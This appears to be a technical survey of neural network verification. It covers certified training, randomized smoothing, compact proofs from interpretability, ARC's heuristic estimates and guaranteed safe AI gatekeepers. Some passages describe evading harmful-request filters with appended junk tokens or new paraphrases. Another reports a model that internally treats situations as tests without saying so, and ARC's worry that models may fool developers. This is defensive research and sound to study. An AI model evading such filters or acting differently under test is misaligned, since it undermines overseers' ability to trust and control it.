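Size still matters when the design stays the same, but training made a bigger difference than width in Konstantin Kaulen's tests. He ran α,β-CROWN on image classifiers that he had trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For small changes to CIFAR-10 images, 6.6 percent of tasks timed out on the standard network and 14.3 percent on a wider version. When he trained the same two designs to withstand changes four times as large, about 1.3 percent timed out on either.

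Some of the properties that people would like to prove about language models are false, so no verifier can prove them. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next token in 21 percent of cases. To prove anything in those cases, developers would have to make the model more stable or choose another property. A different next token may be harmless, since the model could go on to write an equally good answer in other words.

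A model whose output stays the same can still be unsafe. For example, a chat model that explained how to build a weapon in response to every version of a request would be perfectly stable. Faster verifiers would handle larger changes to the input and longer texts, but they would still need a specification that distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones.

The properties closest to real safety requirements come from control tasks. In one benchmark, cersyve, the tools have to prove that a system starting in a safe region never leaves it. The proof covers every state within set limits, not just states near a few examples. But the systems have only two to six physical variables, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

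The competition's language task, safeNLP, is more modest. A language model turns each sentence into an embedding, and a small network classifies the embedding, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier must prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in a box that contains the sentence and a set of its paraphrases. Such a network could act as a verified filter in front of a much larger model. However, the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the embeddings, so a new paraphrase may land outside the box and get past the filter.

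## Does making a network verifiable make it worse at its task?

Developers can train a network to be much easier to verify, but it then usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Researchers have measured this loss most carefully for image classifiers, usually comparing results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. A classifier's ordinary accuracy is the share of test photos it classifies correctly. Its certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with a proof that no permitted change to the photo alters the answer. The two standard limits allow each colour value to change by up to 2 or up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

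### Certified training

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training photos. To make a network f robust, developers would like to reduce the loss on the worst permitted version of each photo. For a photo x of class y, that loss is

max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ that differ from x by at most ε in each colour value

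Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so developers estimate it. In adversarial training, they attack the network and use the worst version of the photo the attack finds. This estimate can be too low because the attack may miss the worst case. In certified training, they use bound propagation, usually with simple intervals. This estimate is never too low, but it may be far too high.

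Training on interval bounds changes how a network computes its answers. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1. One network computes ReLU(x), and another computes 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x). Both return x, but the interval bounds on the output are 0 to 1 for the first and −2 to 3 for the second. Training on these bounds therefore penalises the second network even though its answers are identical. It favours networks that don't rely on large terms cancelling. Such networks are easier to verify, but the restriction excludes many networks that classify photos well.

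Tighter bounds might be expected to give better networks. However, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, report that simple intervals, the loosest bounds, work best. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss jump or react sharply when the weights change slightly, so it is harder to minimise. Most of the best recent methods combine both estimates. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

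(1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (interval bound on the loss)

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) set α to 0.004 for changes of 2 steps and 0.5 for changes of 8 steps. The combined loss is no longer a true upper bound, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

With ordinary training, the seven-layer network that most of these researchers use classifies 91.3 percent of test photos correctly. Certified training gives the following results, in percent:

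| Year | Method | Ordinary accuracy (2 steps) | Certified accuracy (2 steps) | Ordinary accuracy (8 steps) | Certified accuracy (8 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 71.5 | 54.0 | 46.3 | 33.4 |
| 2021 | Interval training (IBP) | 66.8 | 52.9 | 48.9 | 35.0 |
| 2022 | SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |
| 2023 | SABR | 79.2 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 35.1 |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | 80.1 | 63.2 | 53.4 | 35.4 |
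| 2026 | CC-Dist | 81.6 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 35.5 |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |

For changes of 2 steps, the loss of ordinary accuracy shrank from about 24 points in 2021 to about 10 in 2026, while certified accuracy rose by 12 points. Progress was much smaller for changes of 8 steps. The newest networks still misclassify almost half of unaltered photos, and SortNet, which uses a specialised architecture, still has the best certified accuracy. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that adding artificially generated training photos raised SortNet's certified accuracy to 41.8 percent.

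Both methods from 2026 start with an adversarially trained network, called the "teacher". De Palma's CC-Dist trains a second network to match the teacher's internal values and to satisfy the interval bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which trains the second network to match the probabilities that the teacher gives each class.

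Some of the apparent progress is due to better tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tried 300 combinations of settings for each method. With good settings, plain interval training reached 52.6 percent ordinary and 35.1 percent certified accuracy for changes of 8 steps, close to the newest methods. They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test photos. Results were worse when they chose settings on separate photos, so published figures are probably somewhat too high.

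### Networks with limited sensitivity

Designers can also limit how quickly a network's outputs change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. The distance here is usually Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the answer then can't change within a radius of

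(highest class score − second-highest score) / (L·√2)

With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the radius is about 0.49. The calculation takes a single run of the network.

A small L is hard to find. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid L, but ten layers that can each double a distance give L = 1,024, which shrinks the radius to about 0.0005. Designers therefore use layers with a limit of 1, for example layers that rotate their inputs without stretching them.

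Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such a network, *LipNeXt*, with 512 million parameters. It reached 92.7 percent ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81.7 percent certified accuracy for a distance of 36/255. A change of that size can shift one colour value by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 steps each. The best network from 2021 in their comparison had 76.3 percent ordinary and 62.6 percent certified accuracy. Part of the gain comes from generated training photos. Without them, the best LipNeXt network reached 85.0 percent ordinary and 73.2 percent certified accuracy. The 92.7 percent ordinary accuracy is slightly higher than that of the seven-layer network with ordinary training, but that network is much smaller. The best unconstrained classifiers, which learn from far more photos, exceed 99 percent.

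Within the LipNeXt design, a larger network had both higher ordinary accuracy and higher certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues made the network's layers four times as wide and tested it on photos from 400 classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection. Ordinary accuracy rose from 40.5 to 51.7 percent, and certified accuracy for a distance of 1 rose from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. Training for guarantees against larger changes still reduced ordinary accuracy. On the full ImageNet collection, a network with two billion parameters had 57.0 percent ordinary accuracy when trained for a distance of 36/255, but 41.0 percent when trained for a distance of 1.

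This approach doesn't yet work well for transformers. Their attention layers multiply quantities that each depend on the input, so there is no fixed limit on how quickly the output can change as the input changes. Researchers have built versions of attention with such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for other image networks.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

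Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robustness and accuracy conflict on certain data. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a version with specific numbers, in which each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One feature equals the class 90 percent of the time. Each of d further features is the class times 10/√d, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

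If d is 10,000, each of these further features is shifted towards the right class by only 0.1, so it is almost useless alone. Averaging them reduces the noise to 0.01, so their average almost always indicates the right class. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can turn each shift of 0.1 into −0.1, and then the average almost always indicates the wrong class. The first feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature withstands the attack, but its accuracy is 90 percent instead of almost 100.

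Every classifier faces this conflict, because after the attack, an example whose first feature is right looks exactly like an unaltered example of the other class whose first feature is wrong. A classifier that labels the unaltered example correctly must therefore mislabel the attacked one. As a result, a classifier with 99 percent ordinary accuracy can be right at most 9 percent of the time under this attack.

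Yang and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that small changes to real photos don't turn typical members of one class into typical members of another. If examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class of the nearest example stays correct under any change smaller than r, because the changed photo is still less than r from its original and more than r from every example of another class. Yang and colleagues found that even the closest CIFAR-10 photos from different classes differ by about 54 steps in at least one colour value. Changes of 8 steps are far too small to make the classes overlap.

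The reply shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists for these photos, but not that training can find it. The classifier in the proof is built from every example, whereas developers have only the training photos, and choosing the class of the nearest training photo works poorly on new ones.

### What intervals can certify

If a suitable continuous function exists, some network that closely approximates it can be certified using interval bounds. Baader and colleagues proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) that for any continuous function f on a bounded region and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box of inputs are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f.

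Their proof cuts the range of f into thin slices of height δ/2. For each slice, a small network outputs 0 where f is below the slice and 1 where f is above it. The full network adds these outputs and multiplies the sum by δ/2. Since the full network never subtracts one slice from another, large terms can't cancel as they did in 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x). For any box, the intervals can be wrong only about the few slices near the minimum and maximum of f on that box.

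So the range of functions that networks can represent doesn't rule out guarantees. But the construction relies on a grid of points across the input space. With even ten points along each of a CIFAR-10 photo's 3,072 dimensions, the grid would have 10^3,072 points, so nobody could build the network.

Wang and colleagues extended the theorem to many other types of network in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) and proved that no efficient construction exists in general. If one did, it could quickly turn a network that encodes a hard formula into a close copy with tight bounds, and a single interval calculation on the copy would solve the formula. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't determine how hard it is to build a certifiable network for photos.

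*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This is compatible with the theorem by Baader and colleagues, because that theorem allows a different network for each required level of precision, while Mirman and colleagues fix the network first and then choose the specification. Their result applies to interval analysis, and a tighter verifier may still prove the specification.

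### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's layers. The system adds random noise to a photo many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise for each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p, and p is greater than ½, the system's answer can't change within a Euclidean distance of

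R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

A normally distributed value has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Moving the photo by a distance R shifts the cloud of noisy copies by R/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, all the copies that produce other answers lie on the side the cloud moves towards. Even then, the original answer keeps its majority until the shift reaches Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations.

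Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it from samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses σ = 0.25 and 10,000 samples, with a 0.1 percent chance that the estimate of p is too high. If 9,000 of the samples give the same answer, p is at least about 0.89 and R is about 0.31. If all 10,000 agree, p is at least 0.9993 and R is about 0.80. To certify twice that distance with the same noise, about 90 billion samples would all have to agree.

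More noise gives a larger radius with fewer samples, but it also makes the photo harder to recognise. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) reports that the original method, published by Cohen and colleagues in 2019, certified 61 percent of CIFAR-10 photos for a distance of 0.25 and 22 percent for a distance of 1. Ordinary accuracy was 75 percent in the first case and 66 percent in the second. Newer systems first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of network that also generates images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combines such a model with an 87-million-parameter transformer, and varies the noise between photos because no single level works well at every distance. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing still provides guarantees only against small attacks and still lowers ordinary accuracy.

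A guarantee that holds up to a Euclidean distance R allows all d input values to change by R/√d at once, so it allows less change per value when the input has more values. With R = 0.80, each value can change by 3.7 steps in a CIFAR-10 photo with 3,072 values, but by only about half a step in a photo with 150,528. To keep the same guarantee per value, R has to grow with √d. Larger photos may remain recognisable under more noise because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, but this doesn't always make up for the difference.

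### Smoothing for language models

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to text, because there are no intermediate values between words. A smoothed text classifier can instead label many copies of the text, each with random words hidden, and take a vote. Suppose it keeps each word with a probability of 10 percent and gives the same answer at least 95 percent of the time. If an attacker replaces five words, all five are hidden in 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of cases. The attack can therefore change at most 41 percent of the votes, which leaves the original answer with at least 54 percent. With six replaced words, the proof fails. Zeng and colleagues reported in 2021 that such a method certified more than half the articles in a news collection against changes to any five words. The guarantee covers only the article's topic label, which is much simpler than a chat model's answer.

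*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) uses a related idea to protect a filter that detects harmful requests. Attackers can sometimes get past such a filter by adding a string of meaningless tokens to the end of a request. The system erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs the filter on every version. If the attacker added no more tokens than the limit, one of these versions is the original request, so the system catches the attack if the filter would have caught the original.

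For up to 20 added tokens, this takes 21 runs of the filter. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of runs grows quickly, because there are 161,700 ways to erase three tokens from a 100-token text. The system may also reject more harmless requests, since it blocks a request if any shortened version looks harmful. The proof doesn't cover reworded requests or guarantee that the filter recognises harm in the first place.

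### Task, training and proof

De Palma's experiments, together with the accuracy of ordinary training, help separate the sources of the loss on CIFAR-10. All the figures are for the same seven-layer design, in percent:

| Measure | 2 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy after ordinary training | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Ordinary accuracy after adversarial training | 88.2 | 78.2 |
| Ordinary accuracy after certified training | 81.6 | 55.1 |
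| Accuracy under attack after certified training | 70.7 | 36.8 |
| Certified accuracy after certified training | 64.6 | 35.5 |

The verifier accounts for little of the loss once training is over. The share of photos on which the network is truly robust lies between the figures in the last two rows, so a perfect verifier could add at most about 6 points for changes of 2 steps and about 1 point for changes of 8. Giving the verifier more time wouldn't help much either. When Kaulen and colleagues cut its time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per photo, the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy stayed the same.

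The largest loss of accuracy comes from training a network so that a verifier can handle it. Moving from adversarial to certified training lowers ordinary accuracy by about 7 points for changes of 2 steps and 23 points for changes of 8. The adversarially trained networks were also more accurate under attack, at 73.3 and 41.6 percent, but De Palma could certify them on only 1.2 percent of the first 500 photos for changes of 2 steps and on none for changes of 8. Better training methods have reduced the loss for small changes. For larger ones, De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits, and SortNet's better results suggest that a different architecture may help.

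Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by about 3 and 13 points. Since the classes in CIFAR-10 don't overlap at these distances, a classifier could in principle avoid this loss, but learning one may require more photos or a larger network. On easier tasks, the total loss can be small. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ordinary training reaches 99.5 percent accuracy. Melis and colleagues reached 98.9 percent with certified training, and certified 94.0 percent of the digits against changes of up to 76 steps in every pixel.

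## Does understanding how a model works shorten proofs about it?

Certified training changes a network to make it easier to verify. Another approach leaves the network as it is and bases the proof on an explanation of how it works. A proof that treats the network as a black box requires running it on every input. A shorter proof needs facts that cover many inputs at once, and finding them requires reverse-engineering the trained network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this by working out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned.

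### Finding the largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests the idea on transformers with a single attention layer and about 8,300 parameters. Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is trained to output the largest. The 151 networks, trained from different random starting points, got 99.92 percent of inputs right on average. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can run all of them to find a network's true accuracy and compare it with the accuracy each proof guarantees.

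The networks had learned a simple algorithm. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, so 10 gets about 41 times as much weight as 7. The layer then copies the number with the most weight to the output, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a program, given the weights of any network of this design, never returns a figure above that network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on one particular network. The record makes up almost the whole proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the record. Since the general argument holds for every network of this design, a mistaken explanation lowers the accuracy that the proof guarantees but can't make the proof wrong.

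The longest proof runs the network on every input. A shorter one uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For example, it replaces the input 20, 5, 50, 30 with simpler sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others, such as 20, 20, 50, 30 and 5, 5, 50, 30. If the network is correct on all of these, it is also correct on the original. The proof also assumes the worst-case order of the numbers, which leaves about 87,000 combinations of largest, last and third number to check.

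A still shorter proof skips these combinations and takes the worst case of several parts of the calculation separately, which can lose a lot of information. Suppose a score is the sum of y and 10 − y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 10, but taking the worst case of each term separately guarantees only that it is at least 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average effect of a shared quantity from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. In the example, moving 10 − y into the first term gives exactly 10.

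| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Take worst cases separately, after moving averages | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Take worst cases separately, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

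The last column shows how many values are needed to describe the network's behaviour, given the proof's assumptions about its structure. Without any assumptions, the description needs a score for each of the 64 possible answers to each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion values. The proofs that used more of the explanation were shorter but guaranteed lower accuracy. Even the 95.3 percent guarantee allows almost 800,000 wrong answers, while the networks make about 13,000.

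The last two proofs are about equally long, but one guarantees twice as much because it uses an additional fact about the network. The guarantee also depended on how well the explanation fitted each network. Gross and colleagues measured the ratio of the strength of the main attention pattern, which gives larger numbers more weight, to that of the next strongest. In the proof strategy with the clearest trend, this ratio accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the guarantee between networks.

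### Small errors that add up

Much of the lost accuracy comes from parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. The attention pattern is the product of several matrices. Replacing the whole product with its main pattern causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately would take less computation, but the proof then has to allow for the small errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guarantees almost nothing.

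If 10,000 errors are each either 0.01 or −0.01, with random and independent signs, their sum usually lies between −2 and 2. A proof that can't rule out all the signs agreeing has to allow for a sum of 100 or −100. If the next layer adds up errors in the same way, the overestimate grows again.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation for why such errors do not build up across layers. If they are right, proofs about deep networks may stay long even when people understand everything that matters to the networks' behaviour. The networks they studied had only one layer, which removed most of this difficulty, but they still found no computationally efficient way to bound the copying step.

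Later work has mostly reversed the method, using proofs to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any explanation of a network's mechanism, because an accurate explanation strengthens the guarantee and a simple one shortens the proof. The 2026 results by Ladner and Althoff and by Zhang and colleagues also connect verifiers with explanations, but they don't provide a short proof about a whole language model.

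### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their work, has developed this idea into what it calls heuristic arguments, which use a model's structure to estimate a quantity. A heuristic argument treats two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection, which changes the estimate.

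The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a detector that reports a catastrophe only if a model's output meets three conditions. Each condition holds for one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

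If a single cause turns out to trigger all three conditions, the estimate rises to 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Without information about how the conditions are related, the lowest upper limit anyone can prove is also 10⁻⁶. Missing information therefore weakens a proof but can make a heuristic estimate badly wrong.

ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they never rely on the assumption that a model's behaviour on untested inputs resembles its behaviour on tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs and outputs 1 on all of the 100 that someone tries at random. A statistician would conclude that the average output is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator that uses 0 as its default for untested inputs would count only the 100 known cases and return 0.0001, until someone supplies an explanation of the pattern.

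Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* defends this rule on the grounds that training has optimised the model to look good, and quite possibly to fool its developers, so good behaviour in tests may be poor evidence of how it behaves in other situations. But the rule can also hide danger, because the method's safety depends on the quality of the explanations that go into it. If an output of 1 means a catastrophe, the network in the example may fail on every input while the estimator reports a risk of one in ten thousand.

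### The matching sampling principle

The programme rests on the belief that whenever a computation does something a simple estimate wouldn't predict, there is a structural reason for it. ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, makes this more precise. Let M be a network that receives a question c and a random input x. The conjecture is that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator, and that every network of that architecture has an explanation, at most about as long as its list of weights, with which the estimator achieves

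average of (estimate − true mean)² ≤ ε² · average variance of M(c, x)

Both averages are over random questions c, and the true mean is over x. The right-hand side is the error expected from averaging 1/ε² random samples, and the estimator may take about as long as running those samples. The conjecture includes the question c because the explanation could otherwise simply contain the answer. The conjecture is not yet fully formal because nobody has exactly defined "mechanistic".

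An explanation may exist but be impossible to find in practice. ARC therefore has a second version of the conjecture, in which finding the explanation takes at most about as long as training the network. If this were true, training and explaining a model would together take at most about twice as long as training alone, however capable the model was.

In *returning to arc* (2026), ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers.

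Cryptography gives one reason for doubt. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would not reveal how it works. To get around this, ARC proposes recording each piece of structure as it forms during training. An outside auditor who received only the final weights might then be unable to find an explanation that the developer could have recorded.

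### Results for random networks

ARC's best results concern networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network without running it on any inputs. They describe the values in each layer by their averages, how they vary together, and further numbers that measure how far they are from a normal distribution. They then use each layer's description to calculate the next layer's.

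For example, if the input x to the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) follows a standard normal distribution, each ReLU has an average of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34, so the average of y is about 0.80. Treating the two ReLUs as independent gives an estimate of 0.68 for the variance of y. But whenever one of them is positive, the other is 0, and including this relation lowers the estimate to the correct value of 0.36. Tracking more relations generally improves the estimate but takes more computation.

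On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 nodes, the method beat random sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the events became rarer, which is promising for estimating the risk of catastrophic failures. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, a high-precision estimate takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, where n is the width and ε² is the average squared error.

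Trained networks are a harder problem because training creates the structure that an explanation has to capture. ARC admits in its overview that on this part of the programme it doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". The talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier experiments on transformers with one to four layers, in which estimates based on the network's internals did better than plain sampling but worse than the best black-box methods.

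Wu and colleagues' theorem also bounds only the average error over randomly chosen weights, not the error for a particular trained model. Even an accurate heuristic estimate for such a model isn't a guarantee, but developers could use one to look for rare failures or to train against them.

### How well can anyone explain a large model?

The best-known teams working on large models have moved away from trying to explain them fully. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and partial methods have become more urgent because newer models solve more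 problems without writing down their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

One of the partial methods translates a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe a list of internal values in words and another to reconstruct the values from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Such descriptions help investigators, but a proof can't use them unless someone bounds, for every input, what they leave out.

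Some researchers are more optimistic about full explanation. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that most individual neurons in large models are understandable. A neuron here is a node in one of the layers between the attention layers. Cammarata separates each neuron's positive and negative activity and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, about 90 percent of these halves have one main function, 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of an older model's neurons interpretable. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are rarely active, easy to describe briefly, and predictable.

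If these findings hold up, they remove one obstacle to explaining large models, but a proof needs more than a good description of each neuron. Cammarata's essay describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to stories about other voyages. Someone studying the model can often ignore the weak responses, but a proof has to bound them for every possible text. It must also account for the unexplained neurons, which would number in the tens of thousands in a model of this size. Finally, it must allow for the possibility that these small effects add up.

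In the transformers that find a maximum, removing the part of attention that depends on the order of the numbers left average accuracy at 99.93 percent. That part was irrelevant in practice, but the proofs still had to account for it. Even though people understood the main algorithm of these tiny networks, the shortest proof in the table lost about 30 percentage points. Nobody has an explanation of a frontier model complete enough to start such a proof. Short proofs are more realistic for small components, or for networks that developers train to keep unexplained effects small, although certified training suggests that such training may reduce accuracy.

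## What do guaranteed safe AI proposals promise, and can they deliver it?

Guaranteed safe AI, a family of designs that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to avoid the need for a proof about the whole network. The network can remain a black box because a separate component, the gatekeeper, checks each plan or action the network proposes and allows only those with an acceptable guarantee. If an AI system proposes tomorrow's schedule for a country's power stations, for example, the gatekeeper has to establish that this schedule won't overload any line. That is a much smaller problem than proving the same for every schedule the network could produce, and it needn't get harder as the network gets larger. But the gatekeeper needs a mathematical description of how the proposal would affect the world.

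### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call a system guaranteed safe if a world model, a safety specification and a verifier give it a quantitative safety guarantee. In their formal definition, a policy π assigns probabilities to the AI system's next action, given everything it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes the state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ maps a policy and a world model to a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes this number, or a range for it. The system qualifies if the result lies within limits people have agreed on, such as between 0.9999 and 1.

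The world model returns a set of distributions because there is often no sound basis for choosing one. A pedestrian at the kerb may step into the road or stay put. The model can include both possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier then has to prove safety for each. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour in general. They doubt that anyone can build a model of a person that is both accurate and understandable, and write that there may sometimes be "a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and predictive accuracy". A model that only lists what people might do stays understandable, but the system has to be safe in every case on the list.

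The definition also requires the specification to reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. It requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little.

Each component can be weaker or stronger, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

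| Component | Lower levels | Middle levels | Upper levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model (0), or a trained black-box simulator (1) | Machine-learned causal models that people test against their own (2) or that experts fully audit (3) | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics (4), or proofs that hold in every possible world and need no model (5) |
| Specification (0–7) | None (0), human judges' intuitions (1), or rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets (2) | Hand-written formulas for limited properties (3), formulas that use neural networks for some human concepts (4), or AI-written formulas that people audit (5) | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties (6), or everything people might want in every context (7) |
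| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee (0), or tests, from improvised ones to automated attacks that use the system's internal states (1–5) | Searches that would cover every case if they ran forever (6–7) | Searches with a known limit on what they have missed (8), proven limits on the probability of failure (9), or such proofs in a form short enough for people to check (10) |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The ranking doesn't account for how feasible each level is, and a world model can reach the top level only when the specification doesn't mention the world, as in a proof that a sorting routine works. A proof that a plan won't hurt anyone depends on facts about things like weather and people, so its world model can reach level 4 at most. A system can also mix levels, for instance by modeling its own sensors in physical detail and the people around it much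 more loosely.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting the specification from a definition of harm. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default and another action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose outcomes range from 0 to 1 and the default for a patient is 0.7. A drug that leaves the patient at 0.5 does harm if another treatment would have led to 0.8, but not if every alternative would also have led to 0.5. If the default were 0.4, the drug would do no harm in either case. Whether the drug does harm therefore depends on the default, which someone has to choose, and no verifier can check whether that choice was right.

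### What a cautious gatekeeper refuses

Suppose a gatekeeper allows an action only if every world model it retains gives a chance of harm below 1 in 10,000. It retains two models, one giving a chance of 1 in a million and the other 1 in 1,000. The gatekeeper refuses the action because the second figure is ten times the limit. If the first model is correct, the gatekeeper has needlessly refused an action that was a hundred times safer than the rule required.

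A less cautious gatekeeper could average the two estimates, weighted by how probable each model is. It would then allow the action if the second model had a probability below about 10 percent. But if the second model were correct, that action would carry ten times the permitted risk. Averaging limits the expected harm given current beliefs, whereas the stricter rule limits the harm under whichever retained model is true.

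Under the stricter rule, adding another model can reduce the number of actions that pass but never increase it. If each model wrongly flags 5 percent of safe actions and their mistakes are independent, ten models let through 60 percent of safe actions and a hundred let through 0.6 percent. Real models share many assumptions, so their mistakes overlap and they block fewer safe actions than this.

A gatekeeper will also pass routine proposals more easily than original ones, such as a new type of drug. Models that fit the same data tend to agree about actions people have taken many times, because the data include the results, but they can disagree widely about actions nobody has tried. Original proposals are much of what people want from a highly capable system, so this is a real tradeoff between capability and guarantees. New evidence can reduce it. If a laboratory experiment rules out the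 pessimistic model, the same rule will allow an action it previously blocked.

The limit must also get stricter as a system does more, because the risks of separate actions add up. To keep the total risk below 1 percent over a million actions, a gatekeeper could set the limit for each action at 1 in 100 million. World models of people or living things are rarely accurate enough to justify such a low estimate of risk.

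### Bounding harm when the true model is unknown

In practice, someone has to decide which world models to keep. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to a committee whose members each have a theory that fits the data. One of them is right, but nobody knows who. A majority vote can pick the wrong theory, because the member who is right may be in the minority. But the highest of the members' estimates of harm is always at least as high as the estimate of the member who is right.

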